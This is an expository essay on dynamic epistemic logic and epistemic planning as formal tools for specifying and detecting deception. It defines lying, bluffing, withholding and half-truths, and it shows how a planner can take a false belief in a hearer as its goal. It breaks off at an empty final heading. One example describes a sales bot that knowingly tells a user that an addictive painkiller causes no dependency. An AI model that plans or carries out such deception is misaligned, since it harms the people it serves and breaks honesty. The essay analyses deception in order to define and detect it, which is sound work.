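# Epistemic Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Specifying and Detecting Deception

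## How logic represents beliefs, actions and plans

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. An ordinary planner reasons about facts, such as where a parcel is. An epistemic planner also reasons about what agents know and believe, including what they believe about one another, and its goals can be about those beliefs. The usual mathematical basis for epistemic planning is dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics that describe how information changes when someone looks in a box, makes an announcement or whispers to a friend.

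Deceiving someone means causing them to have a false belief. Describing this exactly requires a notation for who believes what and a rule for working out how an action changes those beliefs, and dynamic epistemic logic has both. Planning works in the other direction. It starts with the beliefs somebody wants to bring about and looks for actions that would produce them.

The static logic of knowledge and belief came first. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, credit the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with founding it in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Early dynamic systems covered public announcements and announcements to groups cut off from everyone else. The general method came from Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, who had presented an earlier version in 1998.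 They represented actions with the same kind of structure that logicians already used for situations, and their aims included representing lying and other deceptive actions. Planning came about a decade later. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, used these structures as the actions a planner chooses among. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel had independently begun work on the same idea in 2010.

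### Worlds, arrows and belief

*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) uses an example in which three agents, A, B and C, are in a room with a box that holds a coin. None of them has seen which face is up, and they all know this. Suppose the coin is actually tails up.

An epistemic model of this situation consists of:

- a set W of possible worlds, with one of them marked as the actual world;
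- a valuation V, which fixes the facts true in each world;
- for each agent a, a relation R_a, which fixes the worlds that a considers possible from each world.

We can draw the relation as arrows, where an arrow labelled a from world w to world v means that agent a would consider v possible if w were the actual world. The coin example has two worlds, t (tails) and h (heads), and t is the actual one. Every agent has arrows from each world to both worlds, because no agent can rule out either one.

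Belief is then truth in all the worlds an agent's arrows lead to. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the condition in one line, where R_a(w) is the set of worlds that a considers possible at w:

B_a p is true at w if and only if p is true at every v in R_a(w).

In the coin model, B_A tails is false at t because one of A's arrows leads to h, where the coin lies heads up. B_A heads is also false at t. Whether p is true at w affects whether a believes p there only if w is one of the worlds a considers possible. The later discussion of error relies on this fact.

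Because B_a p is a formula with a truth value at each world, it can go inside another belief operator. The formula B_B B_A tails is true if tails holds at every world reached by following B's arrows from the actual world and then A's arrows. It has modal depth two because it contains two nested operators. In the coin model it is false, but B_B ¬B_A tails is true, so B believes that A does not believe tails.

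Groups have beliefs as well. "Everyone in group G believes p" is the conjunction of B_a p over the members of G. Common belief is stronger, requiring that everyone believes p, that everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. This means that p must hold at every world reachable by following one or more arrows belonging to members of G. The three agents in the coin room have a common belief that nobody knows the face.

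Baral and colleagues begin that infinite series at level zero, with p itself, so on their definition a common belief is always true. The 1999 paper by Baltag and colleagues has an operator of that sort and another that begins at level one. The series that begins at level one is better suited to studying deception, because it allows a whole group to share a false belief.

These models idealise heavily. An agent believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, however long the proof (philosophers call this logical omniscience), and the models leave out her reasons, her history and her degree of confidence. The 2009 chapter by Baltag and colleagues compares the approach to the study of motion on a frictionless plane. It also argues that the idealisation suits adversarial settings, where it is safe to assume that an opponent has worked out everything she could. This argument is good for somebody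 trying to keep a secret but weaker for somebody trying to protect a hearer, because real hearers fall for fallacies and miss implications, which hearers in these models never do.

### Why deception needs belief

Logicians define different notions of knowledge and belief by imposing different conditions on the arrows, and each condition corresponds to an axiom. The most common logics are S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. S5 normally uses the operator K_a, "a knows", which has the same truth condition as B_a.

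| Axiom | Formula | In words | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (B_a p ∧ B_a(p → q)) → B_a q | a believes what follows from her beliefs | yes | yes |
| T | B_a p → p | what a believes is true | yes | no |
| D | ¬B_a ⊥ | a does not believe a contradiction | yes | yes |
| 4 | B_a p → B_a B_a p | a is aware of what she believes | yes | yes |
| 5 | ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p | a is aware of what she does not believe | yes | yes |

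The important difference between S5 and KD45 is axiom T, which only S5 includes. In an S5 model, the arrows form an equivalence relation, so every world has an arrow to itself and an agent always considers the actual world possible. In a KD45 model, an agent's arrows lead to a cluster of worlds that she cannot tell apart. The actual world may lie outside this cluster, in which case her beliefs can be false.

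The 2009 chapter gives an example in which Amina is in a room with a coin in a closed box and does not know which way up it is. Outside, behind a shut door, a trusted third party tells Bao that the coin is heads up, and then Bao walks in. Amina assumes that he does not know either. The model has three worlds. At the actual world u the coin shows heads, and Bao's only arrow leads back to u. Amina's arrows lead from u to two other worlds, v (heads) and w (tails), at which neither of them can tell v from w. So at u Amina mistakenly believes that Bao does not know which face is up. Worlds u and v have the same facts about the coin and differ only in their arrows, which is how the model represents a mistake about what someone else knows.

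S5 cannot represent a false belief, because every agent must have an arrow to the world she is actually in. Bolander and Andersen, who use equivalence relations for simplicity and leave belief to future work, model the Sally-Ann test, which psychologists use to check whether a child can follow another person's perspective. Sally leaves the room with her marble in her basket, and Ann moves it to a box. In their model, Sally ends up unsure where the marble is, which is correct because they stipulate that everyone is aware Ann might move it. But the story is usually of interest because Sally confidently looks in the wrong place, which no S5 model can represent. A planner restricted to S5 can therefore keep a hearer ignorant but cannot give her a false belief.

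Baral, Bolander and colleagues (2017), who organised a 2017 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, describe in *Epistemic Planning* how knowledge can turn into false belief when some agents do not fully observe an action. They conclude that once a planner works with beliefs, its goals can include giving agents false ones, which requires a formal account of lying and deception.

KD45 has its own restriction, which affects speakers more than hearers. Axioms 4 and 5 imply that people are never wrong about their own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang object that people sometimes are, and give the example of an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. They drop all conditions on the arrows. KD45 cannot describe such an employer, or any other speaker who sincerely misreports her own belief, for example through self-deception.

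### Actions as event models

An action can look different to different people. Someone who looks into a box sees the coin inside, a bystander sees only that she is looking, and a person with their back turned sees nothing. Baltag, Moss and Solecki proposed treating uncertainty about which action is happening in the same way as uncertainty about the state of the world.

An event model has possible events in place of possible worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must hold for the event to occur, and may have a postcondition, which gives its effects on the facts. Each agent again has arrows. An arrow labelled a from event e to event f means that if e occurs, a thinks it may be f. The model marks one event as the one that actually occurs. Looking into a box changes no facts, so its events need preconditions and arrows but no postconditions. Opening the box also changes a fact,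 so it needs a postcondition.

Product update combines an epistemic model with an event model to give the beliefs that hold afterwards. It runs as follows.

1. Form every pair (w, e) of an old world and an event.
2. Throw away each pair in which the precondition of e is false at w.
3. For each agent a, draw an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when a had an arrow from w to v and also has one from e to f.
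4. Copy the facts of w into (w, e), then apply the effects of e, if it has any.
5. Mark as actual the pair made of the actual world and the actual event.

The main assumption, made in step 3, is that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of her uncertainty about the action, except for the combinations that step 2 rules out. After the update, she considers a situation-action pair possible only if she considered both the situation and the action possible.

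An event model describes how an action changes everyone's information, but it has no component for why anyone performed the action. This omission is deliberate. Baltag and colleagues wrote in 1999 that their system captures only the epistemic side of an action and disregards its intentional side.

### The peek, step by step

Now A looks into the box, which is already open. B and C can see that she is looking, but they cannot see the coin from where they stand.

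The event model has two events. In *see-tails*, A looks and sees tails, with the precondition that the coin lies tails up. In *see-heads*, she looks and sees heads, with the precondition that it lies heads up. A can tell these events apart, so her only arrows run from each event to itself. B and C can't, so each of them has arrows from both events to both events. The actual event is *see-tails*, because the coin lies tails up.

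Two worlds and two events give four pairs.

| Old world | Event | Does the precondition hold? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (actual) | see-tails | yes | survives as t′, the new actual world |
| t (actual) | see-heads | no | discarded |
| h | see-tails | no | discarded |
| h | see-heads | yes | survives as h′ |

The new model still has two worlds, one with tails and one with heads, but the arrows between them have changed. Before the peek, A had an arrow from t to h. To have one from t′ to h′, she would also need an arrow from *see-tails* to *see-heads*. She has none, so no arrow of hers connects the two new worlds. B and C had arrows between the old worlds and have arrows between the events, so they still have arrows between the new worlds.

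Reading off beliefs at t′:

- B_A tails is true. A's only arrow leads to t′ itself.
- B_B tails and B_B heads are both false, and likewise for C. Watching somebody look at a coin does not reveal the coin.
- B_B (B_A tails ∨ B_A heads) is true. At t′ A believes tails and at h′ she believes heads, so at every world B considers possible, A has settled the question.
- B_B B_A tails is false, because B considers h′ possible. B believes that A knows the face without having any belief about which face she saw.

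Without its outer operator, the third formula is common belief among all three agents, because A has settled the question at both worlds and no path of arrows leads to any other world. No agent has a false belief yet. Each agent's arrows still form an equivalence relation, so "believes" can be replaced by "knows" throughout, and S5 would have sufficed.

It is no longer enough once somebody misses the action. Suppose that C is distracted and does not see A look. The event model then needs a third event, *nothing*, whose precondition is always true. A and B have the same arrows as before between the two seeing events, C's arrows from those events lead only to *nothing*, and everyone's arrow from *nothing* leads only back to it. Four of the six pairs now survive. Two are t′ and h′, as before, and the other two, (t, nothing) and (h, nothing), reproduce the original model in which no one had looked.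 At t′, all of C's arrows lead to those last two pairs. So C wrongly believes that A does not know the face, and also wrongly believes that B believes this.

C has acquired these false beliefs although no one has told C anything. This is because the model gives C arrows only to *nothing*, which makes C certain that nothing happened. Modelling unnoticed actions this way gives people false beliefs about every action that they fail to notice and that never crosses their mind. A definition of deception that included all these cases would be far too broad. An extra arrow can soften this treatment by making C wonder whether A looked. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) has an example of this kind of possible action, in which Anne may read a letter but actually does not.

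Suspicion is laborious to model, though. In the 1999 paper's examples, three children try to work out which of them have dirty foreheads, and the starting model has seven worlds. In one scenario, two of them whisper to each other while the third pretends to be asleep. She suspects that they spoke, and they are sure that she did not hear. Modelling this takes four events, and the updated model has 24 worlds. The formal version of a related scenario was, according to the paper, the last of several attempts. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, likewise calls designing such models "far from a trivial matter". Some researchers reduce the work by deriving the arrows from a description of who can observe what. For each action, Baral and colleagues sort agents into full observers (A at the box), partial observers (B and C watching) and the oblivious (C distracted).

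Product update also has a flaw that more careful event models cannot fix. If news contradicts what an agent firmly believes, step 2 can discard every world she considered possible. In Belardinelli and Zhang's example, Alice believes she locked her office door, then hears from Bob, whom she trusts, that it was open. The standard update leaves her with no arrows, so by the truth condition she believes everything, including both that the door was open and that it was not. This violates axiom D, and therefore KD45. The standard update describes well how an agent with an open mind comes to believe something, true or false, but not how she revises a firm belief.

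### Beliefs as goals

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts, an action adds some facts and removes others, and a goal is a condition on the facts. In Bolander's example, a father wants to give his daughter a birthday present that is waiting at the post office. The goal is that he is at home, has the present, and has wrapped it. One plan that works is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it.

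If the present should be a surprise, the goal must also require that the daughter does not know that her father has it. This condition concerns her beliefs, which a list of facts about parcels and locations does not contain. It also changes the plan. If she is at home and can see whatever happens there, wrapping the present at home would reveal it to her, so the father has to wrap it at the post office.

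An epistemic planning task makes this precise. It consists of an initial epistemic model s₀, a finite set of actions, each of them an event model, and a goal formula, which may contain belief operators nested to any depth. An action is applicable when the precondition of its actual event holds at the actual world. A solution is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that each is applicable when its turn comes and the goal formula is true in the final model

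s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ a₂ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ,

where ⊗ stands for product update. The question whether any solution exists is the plan existence problem. A classical task with finitely many facts has finitely many states, so a search must end. Updates can go on producing new epistemic models indefinitely, and in general no algorithm settles the question for every task.

Baral and colleagues pose a task of this kind in their version of the coin box, where the box is locked and A has the key. A wants to learn which face of the coin is up and wants B to be aware that she has learned it, without C finding out. In Baral and colleagues' solution, A distracts C, signals to B to look at the box, opens it, and peeks inside. Distracting C does not affect the coin or the box. It only changes what C will believe about the later steps, so a planner can discover its use only by computing C's arrows.

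This definition takes the view of an outsider who can see the actual world. A planner who is herself one of the agents has less information. Before A peeks, she does not know which of the two events will occur, so she must mark both as possibly actual and find a plan that works either way, although she knows she will be able to tell which occurred once she has looked. Bolander distinguishes this plan-time uncertainty from the run-time uncertainty that remains during execution. If the right continuation depends on what A finds, her plan must branch on a condition whose truth she will know when she reaches that point.

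With this in place a deceptive aim is simply another goal formula. Let the coin lie tails up, and let the goal be

B_B heads ∧ B_A tails:

The goal is for B to believe heads while A believes tails. After A peeks at the coin while B watches, A believes tails, but B still considers both faces possible. If the operators stood for knowledge, no plan could achieve the goal, because by axiom T, K_B heads and K_A tails together imply that the coin lies both heads up and tails up. With KD45 belief the goal is consistent, and whether a plan exists depends on the available actions.

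In the original coin domain, no sequence of opening, peeking, signalling, distracting and truthful shouting will make B believe the coin lies heads up. Baral and colleagues assume that agents are truthful, and their only announcement, that the coin lies tails up, can be made only if it is true and the speaker believes it. A planner needs another action, most obviously a false announcement.

There are other ways to reach this goal, because the goal formula constrains only the final model. Suppose the coin had started heads up, A and B had both seen it, and A had turned it over while B was looking elsewhere. B would still believe heads, A would believe tails, and the formula would be true without anyone having spoken. Given only this goal, a planner with both actions available has no basis for choosing one route over the other.

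## Choosing a definition of lying, withholding and deception

A can make B falsely believe that a coin shows heads by announcing that it does or by secretly turning it from heads to tails, but only the announcement can be a lie. Whether A lied depends on what she said, whether she believed it and what she intended B to believe. Event models have no component for her intentions.

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) introduces a logic with operators for belief, intention and communication, and uses it to translate philosophers' definitions of several kinds of dishonesty into formulas. The formulas describe a speaker at a single moment, so describing how the hearer's beliefs change afterwards requires a dynamic logic.

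### Belief, intention and communication

The logic, BIC, has three operators:

- B_a p: a believes p.
- I_a p: a intends p.
- C_ab p: a communicates p to b.

The belief, intention and communication operators have the same kind of truth condition. For example, I_a p is true at a world if p holds at every world that a's intention arrows lead to, which are the worlds compatible with what she intends. Belief obeys KD45. Intention and communication obey only axioms K and D, so a's intentions never contradict one another, and neither do the things she communicates to b. Under further axioms that connect the operators, a speaker is never wrong about what she intends or communicates, and she never communicates anything by accident, because C_ab p implies I_a C_ab p.

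C_ab covers any way of informing someone, with or without words. Sakama and colleagues assume that b receives the message as soon as a sends it, but b need not believe it.

### The formulas

Communication is sincere if the speaker believes what she communicates:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p

Adding the condition I_a B_b p gives intentional sincere communication, in which the speaker also intends the hearer to believe p. For example, A peeks at the coin, sees that it lies tails up, and tells B so in order to inform him.

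A liar communicates something she believes false and intends the hearer to believe it:

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe it false, address it to another person and intend that person to believe it. For example, a salesperson lies if he tells a customer that a product is of high quality, believes that it is not, and intends her to believe that it is. The statement can be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta lies under this definition because he believes the man is somewhere else, even though the man happens to be in the cemetery.

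People usually lie for some further purpose, as when a salesperson lies to get a customer to buy. Sakama and colleagues call one variant of the formula a lie with an objective. In this variant, the speaker intends the hearer to believe some other sentence q, does not believe that the hearer already believes q, and believes that the hearer takes p to imply q. The speaker need not intend the hearer to believe p itself. For example, a woman who falsely tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes it, provided he believes that she cannot talk.

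Some liars know that the hearer will not believe them. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon's example is a crime boss who has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent. The boss tells this man that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot intend the agent to believe that, since the agent is himself an informant. He intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues treat this as a lie about truthfulness:

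C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p

Mahon's broader definition of lying accepts either intention, or both.

A bluffer has no belief either way about what she communicates:

C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In their example, a financial consultant paid by the hour recommends buying stocks without any view on whether stocks are a good idea. He wants the client to think he is an expert and would be equally happy recommending something else. By contrast, a salesperson on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him. This is an intentional bluff, which adds the condition I_a B_b p. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* traces this difference to incentives. An adviser on commission has a reason to lie or mislead in favour of particular products, whereas one paid by the hour has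 a reason to appear better informed than he is.

Withholding involves no communication of p at all:

¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p

A job applicant with a criminal record is withholding it if he does not mention it and intends the employer not to believe that he has one.

The half-truth has the longest formula, because it involves both a true-seeming statement p and a false conclusion q:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b (p → q) ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬q ∧ I_a B_b q

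John wants to marry Mary, and he tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He believes this and intends her to believe it, which satisfies the first three conjuncts. He does not think she already believes that he will have a stable income, but he thinks she believes that a permanent position provides one. The company is almost bankrupt, so he believes that his income will not be stable. He does not tell her this, and he intends her to believe that his income will be stable.

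| Category | What a communicates to b | What a believes | What a intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | p | p | if intentional, that b believe p |
| Lie | p | not-p | that b believe p |
| Lie about truthfulness | p | not-p | that b believe that a believes p |
| Bluff | p | neither p nor not-p | if intentional, that b believe p |
| Withholding | does not communicate p | p | that b not believe p |
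| Half-truth | p, without not-q | p and not-q, and that b takes p to imply q | that b believe both p and q |

### How the categories overlap

Suppose that a communicates p to b and intends b to believe it. Then she is sincere if she believes p, lying if she believes not-p, and bluffing if she believes neither. Exactly one of these holds, because axiom D prevents her from believing both p and not-p. An observer who has established what she communicated and intended therefore only needs to find out what she believed.

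Withholding is less distinct from the others, because anyone who lies that p also withholds not-p. The liar meets all three conditions for withholding. She believes not-p, because she is lying. She has not communicated not-p, because she has communicated p and cannot communicate a contradiction. She also intends b to believe p, which commits her to intending that b not believe not-p, since b cannot believe both.

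By similar reasoning, John withholds the fact that his income will not be stable when he sincerely communicates that he has a permanent position. The categories therefore apply to a speaker and a particular sentence, so a speaker can be sincere about one sentence and withhold another in a single remark. A program that searched for withholding would also report every lie and every half-truth.

The choice of sentence matters for lies too. If a lies that p and sincerely and intentionally communicates q, then by the formula she lies that p and q. An applicant who claims to be skilled in typing and technical writing, but believes he is skilled only in typing, has lied about the conjunction but not about his typing. If a long document were treated as one conjunction, one lie in it would make the whole document a lie.

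In KD45, a speaker always knows whether she believes p, so she cannot bluff about her own beliefs. If she says "I believe p" when she does not, she believes that she is saying something false. The odd result is that an employer who sincerely but mistakenly professes a belief in gender equality, and wants others to accept this, is a liar in BIC.

### Deception as cause and effect

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception requires success, so its definition has to mention the hearer's actual beliefs. Adding B_b p to the formula for an attempt is not enough. As Sakama and colleagues point out, Barry O'Neill had defined deception as I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p, which is true even if b already believed p and a did nothing. If I want a rival to believe wrongly that a road is closed, and he already believes it because of an unreliable newspaper, I have not deceived him.

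What is missing is causation. Sakama and colleagues sketch an extension of their logic with a connective ⇒, where "p ⇒ q" means that q is a consequence of p and implies that both are true. Deception then has four forms:

- by lying: a's lie that p ⇒ B_b p;
- by bluffing: a's intentional bluff that p ⇒ B_b p;
- by withholding: a's withholding of p ⇒ B_b ¬p;
- by half-truth: a's half-truth about p to reach q ⇒ B_b q.

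None of these formulas requires the hearer's new belief to be false. Ibbieta's interrogators believed his lie and found their man in the cemetery, so by the formula he deceived them even though their belief was true. Bluffing makes the problem worse, because a bluffer has no view about p and may easily be right. Adding a conjunct that requires the belief to be false (¬p for a lie or a bluff, p for withholding, ¬q for a half-truth) brings the formulas into line with the definition of deception as causing a false belief.

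A hearer can also keep believing something false because of what somebody did or failed to do. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception by combining four effects on the hearer with two ways of being responsible for them. The examples below mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Effect on the hearer | By commission: a causes it | By omission: a allows it |
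|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | packing a bag to make a thief think you are going away | letting a colleague read a news story you know to be wrong |
| Keeps a false belief | reassuring someone who has begun to doubt it | not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | distracting a forgetful person so that he forgets | not preventing the distraction |
| Fails to acquire a true belief | hiding part of the newspaper | not mentioning a distant earthquake |

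Sakama and Caminada formalised all eight in an earlier paper, using Ingmar Pörn's logic of action and belief. Mahon objects to counting all eight as deception, because the two lower rows describe ignorance rather than false belief. Someone who keeps you from learning the capital of Estonia has not thereby made you believe that it is Riga. A planner restricted to S5 can produce at most the effects in the lower rows. The omissions in the upper rows do involve false beliefs, but they are deception only if allowing a false belief counts as causing it.

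Several of these examples involve no statement. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) develops a dynamic epistemic logic of misdirection that covers what agents observe as well as what they hear, with magic tricks as the main illustration. Still, a definition of deception cannot allow every means of causing a false belief. If a surgeon operates on a man's brain so that he wakes up believing in vampires, she has caused a false belief, but philosophers who require deception to work through evidence say she has not deceived him. A causal connective alone does not distinguish deception from other ways of causing a false belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli make the causal part precise differently, using structural causal games.

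### Lying without an intention to deceive

The formula for lying includes an intention to deceive, a requirement many philosophers now reject. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* surveys the debate. The best-known counterexamples come from Thomas Carson. In one, Bill has seen Bob commit a murder, and he knows that the investigator has clear video evidence that he was a witness. Bob has threatened to kill Bill unless he denies seeing the murder, so Bill denies it. This is a bald-faced lie, which both speaker and hearer recognise as a lie. Bill cannot rationally intend the investigator to believe his denial, or to believe that he is being truthful.

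Neither formula for lying applies to Bill, and none of the other categories does either. He is not sincere. He is not bluffing, because he has a firm belief, and he is not withholding, because he does not intend the investigator to remain unaware of what he saw. The proof that communication is either sincere, a lie or a bluff covers only speakers who intend the hearer to believe what they communicate. A lie about truthfulness and a lie with an objective do not require that intention, but both require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe something. BIC has no category for an untruthful statement made without any intention about the hearer's beliefs.

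Philosophers who want to keep the requirement can deny that such speakers are lying, or argue that they do intend to deceive. Ishani Maitra takes the first approach to another of Carson's examples, in which a student denies cheating to a dean who has proof but punishes only those who confess. She argues that the student merely acts as if he were making an assertion. Viebahn replies that the dean could sensibly ask "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", which would be out of place if the student had asserted nothing. Jennifer Lackey argues instead that the student is being deceptive, because he conceals the confession that the dean needs. He may be, but the standard definitions require him to intend the dean to believe his denial, not just to conceal something.

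Lackey's reply does not work against Vladimir Krstić's example. A murderer, Tony, is hiding in Pinocchio's house and listening when the police arrive. Pinocchio tells them that Tony is not there, knowing that his nose will grow and that the police know what this means. He wants them to believe the truth.

Experiments with ordinary speakers lend some support to dropping the requirement that a liar intend to deceive. Arico and Fallis found that almost all their participants classed bald-faced lies as lies. This is weak evidence, because participants in later studies by Meibauer and by Rutschmann and Wiegmann agreed but also thought that the speakers intended to deceive. Krstić and Wiegmann then tested the Pinocchio story, and clear majorities said that he was lying and that he did not intend to deceive the police. This is the most relevant result, although the story's reliance on a magic nose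 makes it less persuasive.

The simplest response is to delete the intention and define a lie as C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p. Caminada's similar definition requires the liar to utter p and know that p is false. Because knowledge implies truth, this excludes Ibbieta, whose statement was true. When Turri and Turri tested a similar case, 90 per cent of participants said that the speaker had tried to lie but only thought he had. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that participants chose this answer to report that the statement was true. When they reworded both answers to mention that it was true, a clear majority said that he had lied. Belief is therefore a better operator than knowledge for this definition.

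Without the intention requirement, the definition would also count actors, novelists and people making jokes as liars, because they too say things they believe false. Philosophers who reject the requirement usually replace it with another condition, such as that the speaker guarantees the truth of the statement, asserts it or commits to it. BIC has no operator for any of these. The guarantee condition also fits poorly with the cases that motivated it, since it is unclear how Bill could guarantee the truth of something that he and the investigator both know to be false.

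### Deciding what somebody communicated

All of these formulas take C_ab p as given, so somebody has to decide which sentences a speaker's words communicated. That decision can determine whether she lied.

Viebahn discusses a doctor whose dying patient asks after her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows he has since been killed. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most philosophers would say that she misleads the patient without lying, and in BIC this answer is a half-truth. That classification holds only if C_ab is restricted to the literal content of her sentence. But Sakama and colleagues define communication as any method of informing somebody, and the doctor has arguably informed her patient that the son is fine. If so, C_ab also applies to "the son is fine", and the second answer is a lie too.

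Restricting C_ab to literal content does not fully solve the problem. A gardener with a terrible crop who says "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" seems to lie about the crop, even though the literal sentence is about ears. Weissman and Terkourafi gave participants fifteen stories in which a speaker implied something false, and participants judged only two of them to be lies. Wiegmann repeated the study with the speaker's deceptive aim made explicit, and the average rating passed the midpoint in nine of the fifteen. Viebahn proposes that a lie requires commitment to the false content, whether it is literal, implied or shown in a picture. One test is whether the speaker could consistently reply, "I didn't claim that." The doctor could say this about her careful answer, but the gardener could not say it about the crop.

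This is a serious practical difficulty for anyone who wants to apply the formulas to real conversations, because they must do the translation into C_ab themselves before they can use the logic to work out what follows.

### Withholding without a duty to disclose

Suppose a robber breaks into your house and demands to know where your valuables are. You know where they are, but you do not tell him, and you intend him not to find out. Under the formula, you are withholding information, just as the job applicant is.

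Sakama and colleagues use this example themselves. They cite Carson's view that withholding information is wrong if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it, and they acknowledge that their logic cannot express any of these conditions. Their defence is that they are trying to establish what happened, leaving open whether it was justified. This is reasonable for lying, because an untruthful statement is notable whether or not it is justified. It is less convincing for withholding, because people keep many things to themselves, and a poker player who hides her cards is doing what the game requires. The formula does not include what the speaker owes the hearer, so it does not separate these cases from a seller's silence about a faulty brake.

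An operator for obligation can fill the gap. Firozabadi and colleagues had already combined obligation, action and belief to define fraud as violating an obligation while deceiving somebody into believing that one has fulfilled it. The definition of withholding would only need to add that a ought to communicate p to b. A communication protocol could supply the list of required disclosures, but for ordinary conversation somebody would have to write the list, and people will disagree about it.

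### Consequences that nobody drew

Belief, intention and communication in BIC are all closed under logical consequence, so someone who communicates p also communicates everything that p implies, including things neither party has noticed. According to BIC, a person who states the clues to a logic puzzle has communicated the solution, even if they keep it secret. Likewise, a company that hides an important fact across forty clauses of a contract counts as having disclosed it, provided that the fact follows from those clauses.

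Closure also makes it meaningless to count lies. Suppose a salesperson lies that a product is high quality. He also communicates "the product is high quality or Paris is in France", and he intends the customer to believe this because it follows from the lie. He believes it himself, since he believes that Paris is in France. So his lie contains an intentional sincere communication, and infinitely many more of the same kind. Sakama and colleagues recognise closure as a limitation of possible-worlds semantics and do not try to remove it. Applying the formulas only to the sentences the speaker actually used solves the counting problem but not the problem of the hidden clause.

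If an agent intends p and merely believes that p will lead to q, BIC does not imply that she intends q. For example, a witness who intends to tell the truth and believes it will upset the victim's family does not therefore intend to upset them.

The half-truth has a subtler problem. Caminada observes that misleading someone with true statements usually relies on default reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that they would withdraw on learning more. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, then change your mind on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, leaving out information can make a hearer miss conclusions but cannot lead her to false ones. The BIC formula avoids this problem by assuming that Mary already believes the conditional "if John has a permanent position, his income will be stable". Since John believes that he has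 a permanent position and that his income will not be stable, he must think that Mary's belief in the conditional was wrong before he spoke.

Under Sakama and colleagues' formula, two half-truths that lead to the same conclusion always combine into a single half-truth, because anyone who believes p → q also believes (p ∧ r) → q, whatever r is. They appear to have missed this, since they write that two such half-truths do not always combine because the hearer might not draw the conclusion from both statements together. If John added that the company is almost bankrupt, Mary would still infer a stable income under the formula. A definition that handled this correctly would need a conditional that further information can defeat.

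### Influence and persuasion

Logics of influence begin from what one agent can bring about in another. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, combine belief and knowledge with an operator for agency. The formula [a:dstit] p means that a's present choice guarantees p, whatever everyone else does, and that p was not inevitable. With X for "at the next moment", and K_a^post for what a knows given the choice she is making, they define

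Persuades(a, b, p) = K_a^post [a:dstit] X B_b p

Deceives(a, b, p) = Persuades(a, b, p) ∧ B_a X ¬p

Agent a persuades b of p if she knowingly ensures that b will believe p, and she deceives b if she also believes that p will be false. She influences b if she knowingly ensures that b, if rational, will bring something about.

Bonnet and colleagues give the example of a bot that sells painkillers. The bot tells John, who has back pain, that a drug will remove the pain without causing dependency, although it knows that the drug is addictive. John believes the message and takes the drug until his wife Ann finds out and hides the pills. Both the bot and Ann influence what John does, the bot by changing his beliefs and Ann by removing an option. Bonnet and colleagues also classify deception by its expected effects. It is malevolent if the deceiver believes that the false belief will be bad for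 the hearer, and benevolent if she believes that it will be good.

This logic has no separate operator for intention, so an agent can deceive without intending to, as long as it knows that its action will cause a false belief. If a threatened witness knows that the jury will believe his false testimony, he deceives them even if he hopes they won't believe it. This makes the definition easier to apply to a bot, whose intentions may be harder to establish than its information and available actions.

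The requirement of a guarantee is demanding, though. To derive that the bot deceives John, Bonnet and colleagues need seven premises, including one that the bot knows how John will interpret its suggestion. Under this formula, a fraudster whose message fools one reader in a thousand does not deceive even that reader, because nothing guaranteed that the message would fool him. The definition also does not specify the means of deception, and Bonnet and colleagues note that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth. If John knows that Mary will infer a stable income, he deceives her about it, but the formula would be the same if he had lied. As in BIC, the deceiver only has to believe that p is false.

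The formula for malevolence requires a to believe B_b p → bad_b, where bad_b means that events turn out badly for b. This conditional is true whenever events turn out badly for b, whether or not b believes p. Under this formula, a doctor is therefore malevolent if she tells a comforting lie to a patient whose prospects she considers bad in any case. A better definition would compare what happens if the patient believes the lie with what happens if the patient does not.

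### Matching the definition to the purpose

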